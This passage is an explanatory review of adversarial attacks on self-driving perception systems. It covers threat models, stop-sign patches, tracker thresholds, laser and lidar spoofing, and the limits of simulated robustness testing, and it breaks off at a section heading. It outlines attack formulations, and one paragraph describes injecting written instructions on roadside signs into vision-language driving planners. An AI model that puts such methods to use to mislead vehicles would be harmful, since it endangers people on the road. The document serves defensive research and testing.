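# Adversarial examples in safety-critical deep learning: the threat model and the limits of testing in simulation

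## Adversarial inputs, driving systems and the kinds of test

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered or arranged so that a learned model gives a wrong output. Such inputs matter for safety because cars, drones and robots now steer using neural networks, trained on large numbers of images, that turn camera pictures or laser scans into objects, distances, lanes and signs. A person who sticks a printed pattern on a stop sign may cause the network to miss the sign even though every human driver can still read it. Developers and researchers often look for these weaknesses in simulation, where nobody gets hurt, so the value of their tests depends on how well the results hold for the real machine.

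Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* for images they had altered too slightly for a person to notice. AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, labelled the original photographs correctly but the altered copies as ostriches.

Theorists still use the term in roughly that narrow sense. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), for instance, defines it by a pair of images that look identical to the eye but get different labels. Research on driving uses a wider sense that includes conspicuous changes, such as a garish patch on a road sign. Wong, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* that the attacker doesn't need to hide the patch, because a self-driving car has no human driver to notice it.

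An adversarial example differs from sensor noise, rain or glare in that somebody has searched for it. Szegedy and colleagues compared adversarial changes with random noise on small images of handwritten digits. Noise strong enough to make the digits hardly readable still left 51% of them correctly classified, while adversarial changes about a sixteenth as strong reduced the targeted network's accuracy to zero. They describe adversarial inputs as lying in low-probability pockets that random sampling rarely hits but that an optimisation procedure with access to the model finds easily. Bad weather resembles random noise because it may degrade many images, but nothing directs the damage at the model's weakest point. A developer can therefore learn from a long test drive in the rain how the system copes with rain, but very little about whether a pattern exists that defeats it.

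### From sensor to steering wheel

Most driving systems in this literature are modular, with separate components that each do one job and pass the result on. *SoK* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2022), a survey of 53 papers on attacks and defences for driving AI, describes the usual arrangement. Cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) supply raw data. A detector marks the objects in each camera frame with labelled boxes, and a tracker links the boxes from one frame to the next. Other components locate the vehicle and predict where the surrounding traffic will be a moment later. The planner then computes a path and a speed, which a controller converts into steering, throttle and brake commands.

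Tracking determines how much a detection error matters. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019) describes the common design. For each object, the tracker keeps an estimate of position and velocity, predicts where the object should appear in the next frame, and corrects the estimate when the new detection arrives. To guard against detector errors, the tracker opens a track only after the detector has found an object in several consecutive frames, and deletes it only after a longer run of misses. Jia and colleagues take thresholds of 6 and 60 frames as recommended practice for a camera that delivers 30 frames per second.

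An end-to-end system replaces some or all of this chain with one learned network that goes from sensor data to driving commands, but such systems can still include conventional components. Wong and colleagues examined nine open-source agents from a public driving competition, and the more recent ones mostly output waypoints, a short list of positions for the car to pass through. A conventional controller then turns the waypoints into steering and throttle. In some agents, a rule based on satellite positioning also overrides the network when its waypoints stray too far from the route. An attacker who fools the network still has to get past the controller and the rule, if there is one.

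In 2022, Shen and colleagues wrote that industry relied almost entirely on modular designs and built end-to-end ones for demonstration. That description is now out of date. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) describes both architectures as in active use and tests both.

### A stop sign missed in one frame

Suppose a car with a modular system approaches a stop sign at 30 miles per hour, with a camera running at 30 frames per second. The car travels about 45 centimetres between frames. If the detector misses the sign in one frame, the tracker still holds the sign's position from earlier frames, the planner still includes the stop, and the car brakes as normal. With a 60-frame threshold, the tracker drops the sign only after two seconds of consecutive misses, during which the car covers some 27 metres.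 For an attack to succeed, the car must also cover those metres before it reaches the point where it has to start braking. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, put that point at around 15 metres from the sign for this speed.

This is why Jia and colleagues concluded that an attack which merely erases detections could succeed in 98% of frames and still fail. If each miss were independent of the last, a 98% miss rate would give a chance of only about 30% of sixty misses in a row. (In practice neighbouring frames look alike and misses come in clusters, so the figure is a rough guide.)

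Researchers distinguish two levels of result. A component-level result measures the output of one model, such as the share of frames in which the detector misses a sign. A system-level result measures what the whole machine does, such as crossing the stop line or hitting a pedestrian. The two can differ widely. One attack that Wang and colleagues tested hid a stop sign from the detector in 53% of frames, averaged over the approach. But between 15 and 20 metres from the sign, where the car had to commit to braking, the detector still found it in 90.4% of frames, and in ten runs at each of three speeds, the simulated car never crossed the line.

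This is limited reassurance, because the protection depends on the tracker's settings. Wang and colleagues also tried the settings of two open-source driving systems, Baidu's Apollo, which deletes a track after six missed frames, and Autoware, which does so after five. At 30 frames per second, six frames last a fifth of a second, in which a car at 30 miles per hour travels less than three metres. With Autoware's settings and gentle braking from 35 miles per hour, an attack that had produced no violations in the main test made the car cross the line in half the runs.

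An attacker can also target the tracker itself. Jia and colleagues shifted an object's box slightly instead of only erasing it, so that the tracker inferred a false velocity and followed an object that was no longer there. On 20 clips of recorded driving, attacking three consecutive frames was enough in nearly every case, while attacks that only erased the object succeeded at most 25% of the time. No car was under control, so the experiment shows that the track can be corrupted but not how a vehicle would have responded.

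For years, few researchers tested at the system level. About a quarter of the works surveyed by Shen and colleagues did so, and the share was 7.4% for attacks on camera object detection, the most popular target.

### What is real in each kind of test

Tests differ first in whether the system controls the vehicle. In an open-loop test, the system processes a fixed recording, and its output has no effect on the next frame. In a closed-loop test, the system's actions change what it senses next, so a small early steering error affects every later image. *AD²* (2026), a study of attacks on end-to-end driving systems, treats open-loop evaluation as insufficient for this reason. The table below lists the kinds of test roughly from cheapest to most realistic.

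| Kind of test | What is real | What is simulated, staged or absent | Closed loop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded images | Sensor data from an earlier drive; the model under test | No vehicle moves; researchers often add the attack digitally | No |
| Software-in-the-loop | The driving software | Road, traffic, sensor data and vehicle motion | Yes |
| Hardware-in-the-loop | The software and a physical part, usually the on-board computer | Road, traffic, sensor data and usually vehicle motion | Usually |
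| Vehicle-in-the-loop | A physical vehicle with its steering, brakes and tyres | Some or all of the surroundings, and usually the sensor data | Yes |
| Closed track | Vehicle, sensors, road surface, light and weather | Other road users follow a script | Yes |
| Public road | Everything | Nothing | Yes |

In one version of vehicle-in-the-loop testing, which Lambertenghi and colleagues built in 2025 with a small model car, a simulator generates the camera or lidar data, the driving system computes its commands from that data, and the physical car carries them out on a laboratory floor. Motion-capture cameras measure the car's position, and the simulator moves its virtual car to match before it produces the next picture. The team also built a mixed-reality variant, in which the simulator draws only selected objects, such as an obstacle, into the live picture from the car's camera.

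The labels only roughly describe what an experiment contains. Wang and colleagues, for example, combined real camera footage with simulated driving. They printed their attacked stop signs, filmed them from a real road with a phone, measured how often the detector found them at each distance, and fed those rates into a simulated car.

For adversarial testing, the order in the table can mislead, because which test is more realistic depends on whether the doubt concerns the camera image or the vehicle's manoeuvre. The effect of a printed patch depends on the ink, the daylight, the lens and the image sensor. A vehicle-in-the-loop test with synthetic camera data includes none of these, although it uses real brakes. Photographs of a printed patch include all four but don't test braking.

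### The reality gap and the claim at issue

The reality gap is the difference between the results of a simulated test and those of the same test in the real world. It can arise in the sensor data, in the behaviour of other road users, or in how the vehicle responds to its controls. The gap produces two kinds of error in test verdicts. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) call these false confidence and false alarm in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*.

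Testing in simulation gives false confidence when the simulator misses a failure that occurs in reality. Wong and colleagues found that the daytime lighting in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, bleaches the colours of a patch and makes an effective attack harder to produce. If real daylight bleaches the printed patch less, an attack that fails in the simulator could work on the street.

A false alarm is a reported failure that does not occur in reality. Jia and colleagues cite an early example in which altered stop-sign images fooled a detector throughout a digital video sequence, but physical versions of the signs failed to fool it in most frames. False alarms waste engineers' time on defects of the simulator. False confidence is more serious, even when it is equally frequent, because it puts a vulnerable vehicle on the road.

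A driving system can pass its tests in a perfect simulator and still be vulnerable, because the testers may never have tried an attack that works.

The claim under examination is that passing robustness tests in simulation does not show that the real machine will withstand an attacker. Regulators already apply a similar principle to safety testing in general. The United Nations rules on automated driving that UN News (2026) reported in June require virtual testing tools to meet credibility criteria. The proposal for a global regulation, as summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), calls for manufacturers to use virtual, track and real-world testing together.

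The evidence so far does not support the much stronger claim that simulated tests are useless. Physical tests are expensive and dangerous, so researchers would need a good reason to give up simulation. Shen and colleagues put the price of a research vehicle at around $250,000, and most of the attacks aim to cause a crash. Shen and colleagues also compared detection of one attacked stop sign over 20 physical drives with detection in a matching simulated scene, and found an average correlation of 0.75. This is encouraging, but it covers only one attack, and a correlation can be high even when the simulated detection rates are all too high or all too low.

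Writers sometimes conflate the case against component-level scores with the case against simulation. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites the stop-sign result of Wang and colleagues as a reason to evaluate attacks in closed loop on physical hardware. But the car in that experiment drove in a simulator. The simulated closed-loop test gave evidence against using a detector's miss rate to predict what the car will do.

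The two claims also require different evidence. One well-documented case of a real machine failing under an attack that it withstood in simulation is enough to show that passing a simulated test does not guarantee passing a real one. Showing that simulated tests are useless would require running the same attacks in both settings and finding that the simulated results do not help predict the real ones.

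## What an attacker can change, knows and wants

A claim that a car withstood attacks, in a simulator or on a road, means little unless the testers specify which attacks they allowed. They do this in a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can change. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), classifies attacks on machine learning by these three things and by the stage at which the attacker intervenes. Poisoning attacks tamper with a model's training, while evasion attacks, which include adversarial examples, manipulate only the inputs the model receives in use.

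### Goals

Most attacks on driving systems aim to produce one of four kinds of false output. A hiding attack makes the system miss a real object or sign, and an appearing attack makes it detect one that is not there. A third kind leaves the detection in place but gives the object a false distance or speed. An end-to-end system may have no list of objects to falsify, so the attacker tries to falsify the driving command, for example with a steering angle that takes the car out of its lane.

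The consequences depend on both the error and the traffic. Shen and colleagues sort them into safety hazards, traffic violations and loss of mobility. A car that fails to detect the vehicle ahead may hit it. A car that misses a stop sign breaks the law, but it collides only if somebody is crossing. A phantom obstacle, or a traffic light that the system always reads as red, can strand the car and hold up everyone behind it.

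Some attackers need one particular error, while others can use any error. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) stress this distinction in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. An attacker who wants to send a car through a red light has to make the system classify the light as green. Hiding a stop sign is easier, because the attacker succeeds if the system mislabels the sign in any way or fails to detect it.

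### Knowledge

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's architecture and parameters. The attacker can then compute gradients, which measure how a small change in each pixel would affect the output, and use them to find a damaging input quickly. Anyone can get this kind of access to open-source driving systems such as Apollo and Autoware. Getting it for a manufacturer's closed system would take a leak or a lot of reverse engineering.

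A black-box attacker sees only how the model responds. NIST describes methods that use the model's confidence scores, or only its final labels, and typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. That many queries are easy to send to a web service but awkward to run on a car, because the attacker would have to obtain a vehicle of the same type and show it one pattern after another.

In a transfer attack, the attacker avoids the queries by designing the pattern on a surrogate, a model they do have, and hoping that it also fools the target. This can work because models trained for the same task often make similar distinctions and share some weaknesses. Raff, Benaroch and Farris add in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2025) that many vision systems start from the same public, pre-trained networks, so an outsider can guess some of the details. But they also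 cite an evaluation in which attackers with imperfect knowledge succeeded at most 33% of the time, compared with 100% for attackers with full access.

Researchers use the labels "white-box" and "black-box" loosely. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) gives examples, including a "white-box" attacker who lacks the training data, although NIST's definition includes access to it, and a "black-box" attacker who has pre-trained models for the target's task. Anyone comparing two attack success rates therefore has to check what each attacker was given. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, a survey of 271 practitioners, found that all the threat models it examined apply somewhere in industry, but that researchers often assume more access than attackers usually get.

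### Means

Most of the means in the table below come from the classification by Shen and colleagues.

| Means | What it exploits | What the attacker has to reach |
|---|---|---|
| Printed patch or poster | The model's sensitivity to surface patterns | The sign, the road surface, a vehicle or a billboard |
| Pattern from a projector | The same sensitivity, but the attacker can switch the pattern off | A line of sight to the object |
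| Laser or pulsed light into a camera | Glare, or the way many cameras read out an image row by row | A line of sight to the lens |
| Laser signals to a lidar | The sensor may take a foreign pulse for an echo of its own | A line of sight to the sensor |
| Coloured film or tape on a lens | The camera takes every picture through it | The car itself |
| Readable text | Some models take in words along with the picture | Any place in the camera's view |

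Shen and colleagues also list objects with altered shapes, false satellite-positioning signals, fake radar echoes, and sound that disturbs a camera's stabiliser. An object's position alone can do harm. In one attack, a drone held a board at a chosen point in the air, and the lidar detector missed the vehicle in front.

Their classification has no entry for readable text, which became relevant with newer systems. *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems* (Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri, 2025) lists several driving planners built on vision-language models, which process images and text together. An attacker may be able to influence such a planner with a written instruction on a roadside sign. NIST calls the corresponding attack on text-based systems indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads during its task.

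These methods differ in how long they last and which cars they affect. A patch on a sign stays up after the attacker leaves and affects every car that passes. A laser normally affects one car at a time and requires a person or device at the scene. Film on a camera lens also affects only one car, but it stays in place wherever the car goes.

### Changing pixels and changing objects

Most of the theory describes an attacker who edits an image directly. Let x be an image, y its correct label and f the model. The attacker looks for a change δ (delta) that solves this problem:

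maximise L(f(x + δ), y), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's output gets further from the correct label. The norm ‖δ‖ measures the size of the change, and ε (epsilon) is the largest size allowed. Under the commonly used maximum norm, no pixel may change by more than ε. In the attacks that Lopez Pellicer and colleagues tabulate, a typical limit is 0.03 on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. That is about 8 of the 255 steps in an ordinary digital image. Other norms measure the overall size of the change or count the altered pixels. Researchers run the search on many test images and report how often the model ends up wrong.

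The limit is meant to keep the change invisible, in line with the narrow definition of adversarial examples, which Yan and Yin (2025) still use in *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving*. Gilmer and colleagues object that the norm matches human vision poorly. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel is hard to notice but counts as a large change under any of the usual norms. They also looked for a real system where an attacker would have to make the change unnoticeable, and found no compelling example. Someone defacing a stop sign, for example, can use stickers, scratches or paint.

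The second formulation starts from the object. The attacker chooses a pattern p that will be printed once and then seen under many conditions:

minimise, over printable patterns p, the average over t of J(f(R(x, p, t)))

Here t is one set of viewing conditions, such as 20 metres away, slightly from the left, in low sun. The function R renders the pattern into the scene x as the camera would see it under those conditions. J is the attacker's own loss, which is low when the model makes the desired error. A program computes the average over many values of t drawn from the range of conditions that the attacker expects. NIST calls this technique by its common name, expectation over transformation.

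The function R is a small simulator. It contains assumptions about how a printer reproduces colours, how a sign shrinks with distance and how sunlight changes it, and the range chosen for t determines which distances and weather it covers. Even a printed attack tested outdoors has therefore usually passed through a simulation first. If R models the ink inaccurately, the pattern may fail on the road even though the model is vulnerable. A printed patch that fails is therefore not enough to show that the model is robust, because a patch made with a more accurate R might succeed in the same test.

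### The two gaps and the research that addresses them

Shen and colleagues name two gaps between an attack on a model and an attack on a vehicle. The first is between what a person can physically change and the numbers that reach the model. A search may find pixel values that defeat a detector, but there may be no sticker that produces those values in a moving car's camera. The second is between an error in one component and the behaviour of the vehicle. The error can be harmless if the tracker tolerates it, or if the missed object is still too far away for emergency braking to matter.

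The physical formulation helps with the first gap to the extent that R is accurate. It doesn't address the second gap if J scores only the detector's output, as it often does. The stop-sign attack fooled the detector in half the frames but never made the simulated car cross the line, so it failed at the second gap.

The review covers 53 papers, nearly all from 2017 to 2021, of which 48 presented new attacks and 8 presented new defences. It excluded papers that assumed pixel changes without showing how an attacker could make them on a real road, so the counts describe the more realistic part of the field. Even so, two-thirds of the attacks (66.7%) assumed full knowledge of the system, while 24.1% assumed partial knowledge and 9.3% assumed no knowledge of its internals. Most attacks (63.0%) changed the physical surroundings, and 27.8% interfered with sensors. Only six attacks (11.1%) required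 access to the car's software or its development.

Half of the attacks altered the surface of an object, with patches, posters or camouflage. Shen and colleagues suggest that researchers favoured these because they are the most direct way to reproduce pixel changes in the physical world. If so, the literature's emphasis on printed patterns reflects where the research started more than what an attacker would choose. More than 86% of the works concerned perception, mostly cameras (60.0%) and lidar (21.5%), and none studied prediction or planning. Almost all the attacks (96.3%) aimed to produce false outputs. The others extracted private information, and none tried to make a component slow or unavailable.

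Later work has filled some of these gaps. NIST now has a category for energy-latency attacks, which overload a model with computation. In a moving car, a late detection can be as bad as a missed one. Lopez Pellicer and colleagues, who reviewed 237 papers up to May 2025, cite work from 2022 and 2023 on denial of service and on attacks against planning. They count 32 papers on defences and 17 on attacks among those published since 2020 that deal specifically with vehicles and other autonomous systems. The older review had more papers on attacks than on defences, but the two teams selected papers by different rules.

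The second gap has been more persistent. Lopez Pellicer and colleagues find that researchers still evaluate most defences at the perception stage, without following the effects into planning and control. In the older review, only three of the eight defence papers tested against an attacker who knew about the defence.

### The dispute over realism

Sceptics have argued that printed attacks fail against a moving camera, that a sensible attacker would use cruder methods, and that real attackers don't use these techniques.

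Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) made the first argument in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection in Autonomous Vehicles*. They altered photographs of stop signs to defeat YOLO, a widely used object detector, then printed them on A4 paper and photographed the prints from 0.5 and 1.5 metres. At 0.5 metres, the detector found 65% of the unaltered signs and 29% of those altered by the most effective of three methods. At 1.5 metres, the figures were 28% and 27%, so the alterations made almost no difference. They concluded that a car would detect the sign correctly in most frames because it sees the sign from many distances.

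The experiment is weaker than the title suggests. At 1.5 metres, the detector missed most of the unaltered signs too, so the attack had few detections to prevent. One of the paper's attacks on a separate sign classifier grew stronger with distance. The classifier recognised 47% of the altered signs at half a metre but only 7% at 1.5 metres, where it recognised 30% of the unaltered ones. The distances were also short. A sign on an A4 sheet at 1.5 metres looks about as big as a 30-inch stop sign at five and a half metres, which is much closer than the 15-metre braking point.

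Most importantly, Lu and colleagues designed each pattern for a single view, so they were testing the pixel formulation printed on paper. They also asked whether someone could design a pattern that worked in most viewing conditions. Three of the four soon answered that question in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, 2017), which presented physical objects that fooled detectors, though the alterations had to be large. Other teams demonstrated further physical attacks on detectors in 2018, and Shen and colleagues now cite the original claim as an early belief that later work overturned. But a pattern still has to work over a range of distances, as the original claim suggested, and an attack demonstrated at only one distance has not met that requirement.

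Gilmer and colleagues accept that adversarial signs can work but doubt that attackers would use them. An attacker who wants cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over or put a bag over it. This takes no expertise, works in any light and from any angle, and defeats every detector. Signs also fall over in storms, and people wear T-shirts with speed limits printed on them, so developers already have to build cars that cope with missing and misleading signs. In their view, a detector that resists tiny alterations but recognises fewer ordinary signs is not obviously an improvement.

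Raff and colleagues express a similar concern as a formula. Suppose that a model has accuracy A, that a fraction p of its inputs are attacks, and that an error does the same harm whether or not an attacker causes it. Even if hardening the model defeats every attack and costs nothing to implement, it is worthwhile only if it lowers accuracy by less than A × p. With 95% accuracy and one attack in every hundred inputs, that limit is 0.95 percentage points. If only one approach to a stop sign in 100,000 involved an attack, the limit would be just under a thousandth of a point. Raff and colleagues note that the result changes when attacks do far more harm than ordinary errors. That condition is doubtful for a stop sign, since missing one is dangerous whatever the reason.

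The third argument comes from computer security. Apruzzese and colleagues, who include researchers at Meta and Norton, examined how attackers evade deployed spam and phishing detectors. In one case, recounted by NIST, they found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had used simple tricks such as cropping, masking and blurring images. Apruzzese and colleagues found no evidence that anyone had used gradients, but say they can't rule it out. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on detecting network intrusions, repeats this argument.

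None of their case studies involves a vehicle. Neither do NIST's examples of evasion outside research, which come from face recognition, phishing and malware. Phishers send out many cheap attempts and live off the few that succeed, whereas someone who attacks a car may want a single crash. The finding is a good reason to expect simple methods first, but it can't establish how often anyone will attack cars. (Records of interference with vehicles on public roads bear on that more directly.)

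Defenders of the research have four answers of varying strength. A good one is deniability. People notice a fallen sign and repair it, but a patch that passes for graffiti doesn't affect human drivers and may stay up for weeks. Gilmer and colleagues concede that subtlety can help an attacker in this way. Chi, Msahli and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks on Autonomous Driving Systems in the Physical World*, attribute the difficulty of defending systems in the physical world to the greater room for covert action there.

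Cars that run the same software share the same weaknesses, so one successful pattern could work on a whole fleet. This advantage is limited for signs, because an attacker has to visit each one to put a patch on it, just as they would to knock it over. The advantage is greater for patterns that travel, for example on the back of a lorry or on clothing, and for designs that other people can download and print.

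An attacker doesn't need the target model's gradients if a pattern computed on another model transfers to it. One person with some skill can compute the pattern on a surrogate model, and everyone else needs only a printer. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) suggests that an attacker could even do without gradients entirely, by trying random changes and keeping the best. How much this matters for cars depends on how well patterns transfer to closed systems, and the 33% ceiling cited by Raff and colleagues is a reason not to assume that they transfer freely.

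The last answer applies even without an attacker. NIST gives testing against the worst case as the main reason for studying attackers with full knowledge, and a developer may want to know the worst case even if nobody is looking for it. Gilmer and colleagues themselves cite a finding that moving one object around in the background can make a detector miss another, and backgrounds change all the time in ordinary traffic. For this purpose, the search should cover conditions that occur on roads, such as odd angles, dirt and low sun, which a limit on pixel changes describes poorly.

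### A threat model for one stop sign

The table below gives a complete threat model for a stop sign on a road where cars drive at 30 miles per hour.

| Element | Statement |
|---|---|
| Target | A modular car with one forward camera at 30 frames per second; the tracker opens a track after 6 detections in a row and drops it after 60 misses in a row; no stored map of stop signs |
| Goal | Hide the sign; any wrong output will do |
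| Measure of success | The share of runs in which the car crosses the line without stopping |
| Knowledge | The road, the usual speed and the size of the sign; public detectors to use as surrogates; no access to the car's model and no queries |
| Means | One printed patch on the face of the sign, which people can still read; no contact with the car and no interference with its sensors |
| Conditions | Dry road, daylight, normal approach in the lane |
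| Order of moves | The developer fixes the model first; the attacker visits once and doesn't return to improve the patch |
| Why not remove the sign | Human drivers keep stopping, so nobody reports a problem |

The first row determines how good the patch has to be. If the tracker has already picked up the sign, the 27 metres of uninterrupted misses must come before the braking point at 15 metres. The patch therefore has to work from 42 metres down to 15, while the sign's image in the camera grows almost threefold. A threefold change in distance was enough to make the printed attack of Lu and colleagues fail.

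The patch must also keep working once the car is within 15 metres of the sign. If the detector finds the sign again in six consecutive frames, the tracker opens a new track and the car can still brake hard. Assuming a deceleration of 8 metres per second squared, which is hard braking on a dry road, the car needs about 11 metres to stop. The patch therefore has to prevent such runs of detections until the car is roughly 11 metres from the sign.

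With Apollo's setting of six missed frames, the patch needs to start working only about 18 metres from the sign, and a pattern that works over a narrow range of distances may be enough. The attacker, the patch and the detector are the same in both cases, so we can't predict whether the car will stop from a threat model that leaves out the tracker.

Changing the knowledge row changes what the test can show. If the testers give the attacker the car's model, a successful patch proves that a damaging pattern exists, which a developer will want to know, but not that an outsider with public detectors would have found it. A car that withstands the surrogate-based patch may still fail against an attacker with a better surrogate or a more accurate rendering function.

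## What a simulated result proves about the worst case

Testers who have a threat model can run the same scenario in a simulator and on a road. A scenario might be one approach to a stop sign with an adversarial patch in a given light, and the result is whether the car stopped. How much a simulated pass proves about the real car depends on how often the two results disagree and on who picks the scenarios.

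### Scenarios drawn at random

Suppose that testers draw scenarios at random, in proportion to how often they occur in traffic. Let r be the share that fail in reality and s the share that fail in simulation. Let m be the share of missed failures, which pass in simulation but fail in reality, and let a be the share of false alarms, which do the opposite. Scenarios that fail in both settings count equally towards r and s, so they cancel when we subtract:

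r − s = m − a

The total share of disagreements is d = m + a. Neither m nor a can be negative, so the difference between them is never larger than their sum:

|r − s| ≤ d

If the simulated car fails in 1% of scenarios and the simulator and the road give the same verdict in 99.9% of them, the real failure rate is between 0.9% and 1.1%, which is precise enough for an insurer. Testers need to know how often the verdicts differ, but they don't have to know why the simulator differs from the road.

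Even when two estimates of the average failure rate are close, the tests behind them may have found very different failures, as Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*. If m and a are both 5%, then r equals s exactly, but engineers who work from the simulated failures will fix some faults that don't exist and leave real ones in place.

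### Scenarios chosen by an opponent

An attacker chooses scenarios rather than drawing them at random. If the verdicts agree on 99.9% of a million scenarios, they still differ on a thousand. If one of those is a missed failure that the attacker can stage, the attacker can stage it every time, whatever the average rate r. The worst case therefore depends on whether any scenario within the attacker's reach is a missed failure, and no value of d above zero rules that out. Even d = 0 wouldn't rule it out if the attacker can create scenes that never occur in ordinary traffic, because the random draw would never have included them.

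Developers normally fix the failures they see in the simulator. Once none are left, s and a are both zero, so every failure that remains for someone to find in the real car is one that the simulated tests missed.

An attacker still has to find the weakness, and guessing would rarely work. If all the disagreements were missed failures, random attempts would succeed once in a thousand tries. But an attacker with an optimiser doesn't have to guess, as the digit experiment by Szegedy and colleagues showed.

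An opponent may also be able to make some scenarios more common without choosing them freely. If the opponent can make any scenario at most K times as common as it normally is, the share of disagreements among the scenarios the car meets is at most K × d. Vandals who make damaged signs ten times as common as usual would raise a disagreement of 0.1% to at most 1%, and the simulated failure rate would still be a useful guide. At K = 1,000, the limit reaches 100% and the bound is no longer useful. A computed patch normally never occurs in traffic, so no finite K covers it.

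Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM software systems in which more than 60% of the faults were "5,000-year bugs", each of which caused a failure about once in 5,000 years of operation. They use the figure to warn that a search for difficult scenarios may turn up faults whose repair hardly improves average safety. Repairing such faults does matter against an attacker, because someone who knows what triggers one can cause the failure deliberately.

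A worst-case claim needs a limit on the gap that holds for every scenario at once. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) derives a limit of this type. It covers every state of the system and every control input, and it holds with a probability that the user can set. Its size depends on a Lipschitz constant, which caps how fast a quantity can change from one state to a neighbouring one. This is promising for vehicle motion, where the state may be a short list of numbers such as position and speed, and nearby states usually lead to similar results. It is much less promising for camera images, where a small change in the input can change the output completely. (Certified robustness gives guarantees for individual images, but only against limited pixel changes.)

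### What a search inside a simulator finds

Testers can imitate the attacker by searching the simulator for failures instead of sampling at random, but they can't tell from the search alone whether a failure comes from a weakness in the car or a defect in the simulator. Suppose that out of a million scenarios, 100 fail both in the simulator and on the road, 900 fail only in the simulator, and the rest pass in both. The two results agree in 99.91% of the scenarios, yet nine out of ten failures that the search can find are false alarms.

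An optimiser may do worse than these proportions suggest. It moves towards whatever lowers the car's score, so if the renderer shows one shade of red incorrectly, a patch that exploits this error may lower the score more than any patch that would work in print.

In *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025) measured how often failures found in one simulator also occur in others. They searched for road shapes on which three lane-keeping systems would leave the lane, using the simulators Udacity, Donkey and BeamNG. On one 70-metre road with three bends, the same driving model kept the car in its lane in Udacity but not in the other two. They counted a failure as valid only if it occurred in all three simulators. When the search used a single simulator, 47% of the failures it found were valid on average. The share rose to 70%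 when the search ran every candidate road in two simulators and favoured roads where the car failed in both.

The experiment shows that a large share of the failures a search finds can depend on the simulator used, even when the search varies only the shape of the road. An attacker who can adjust every square centimetre of a patch has far more ways to fit it to a particular renderer. The percentages don't estimate how many failures would occur on a real road, because the experiment used no real car. Three simulators can share an error, such as tyres that grip too well, and a failure that appears in only one of them may be real if that one is the most accurate.

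Still, testers can repeat a simulated failure on a track, and if the real car also fails, they have confirmed the fault. At a hit rate anywhere near 47%, this would be a very efficient way to find faults. Testers can't confirm a simulated pass this way, because they would have to try everything else the attacker might do.

Random sampling, by comparison, is slow even in simulation. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) reports a three-week run of simulations on a computer cluster, in which two cars met at an intersection. In one of four versions of the scenario, 707.2 million simulations produced 1,028 failures, or 1.45 per million. In another, failures were more than 500 times as common.

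No test fleet could measure a rate of one in a million in three weeks. With 1,028 failures, the statistical uncertainty is only about 6% either way, but that is the uncertainty in the simulator's failure rate. Zhao and colleagues divide the gap between a simulated and a real estimate into the sampling error in the simulated runs, the sampling error in the real runs, and the bias of the simulator. More simulated runs reduce only the first, and the bias stays the same until somebody improves the simulator.

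### What zero failures prove

Papers on defences often report that a car passed every run. Suppose that the true probability of failure is p in each run and that the runs are independent. The probability of seeing no failure in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which such a clean record would occur only 5% of the time:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Runs without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
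|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 299 | 1% |

For about 30 runs or more, dividing 3 by the number of runs gives nearly the same answer. In the stop-sign experiment by Wang and colleagues, the simulated car completed ten runs at each of three speeds without a failure. Those results are compatible with the simulated car failing up to 26% of the time at any one speed. Pooling the 30 runs lowers the bound to 9.5%, but only if the simulated car drives at each of the three speeds equally often.

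Simulated runs can easily fail to be independent. If a simulator is fully deterministic, a thousand repetitions of one scenario give the same result and count as one run. Testers have to vary the light, the speed and the starting position at random, and the bound then applies to the range of conditions they drew from.

Testing that finds no working patch offers little protection against an attacker who is as persistent as the developer. Suppose the developer tries 59 patches, all made by the same procedure, and none works. Up to 5% of the patches made this way might still work. If the true share is 5%, then by the same formula an attacker who makes 59 more and can find out which of them work has a 95% chance of getting at least one.

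A poor simulator can also look accurate when no failures are recorded. Suppose a car fails in one out of 1,000 real scenarios but never fails in the simulator. The real car has a 95% chance of passing all of 50 road tests, in which case the two records match perfectly. Zhao and colleagues propose accepting a simulator if its estimated failure rate is close enough to the one measured on the road. They warn that when failures are rare, a small road sample will usually contain none, so the comparison may approve a simulator that misses them too. They therefore also want independent evidence about the quality of the simulator's physical models.

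### The mileage argument

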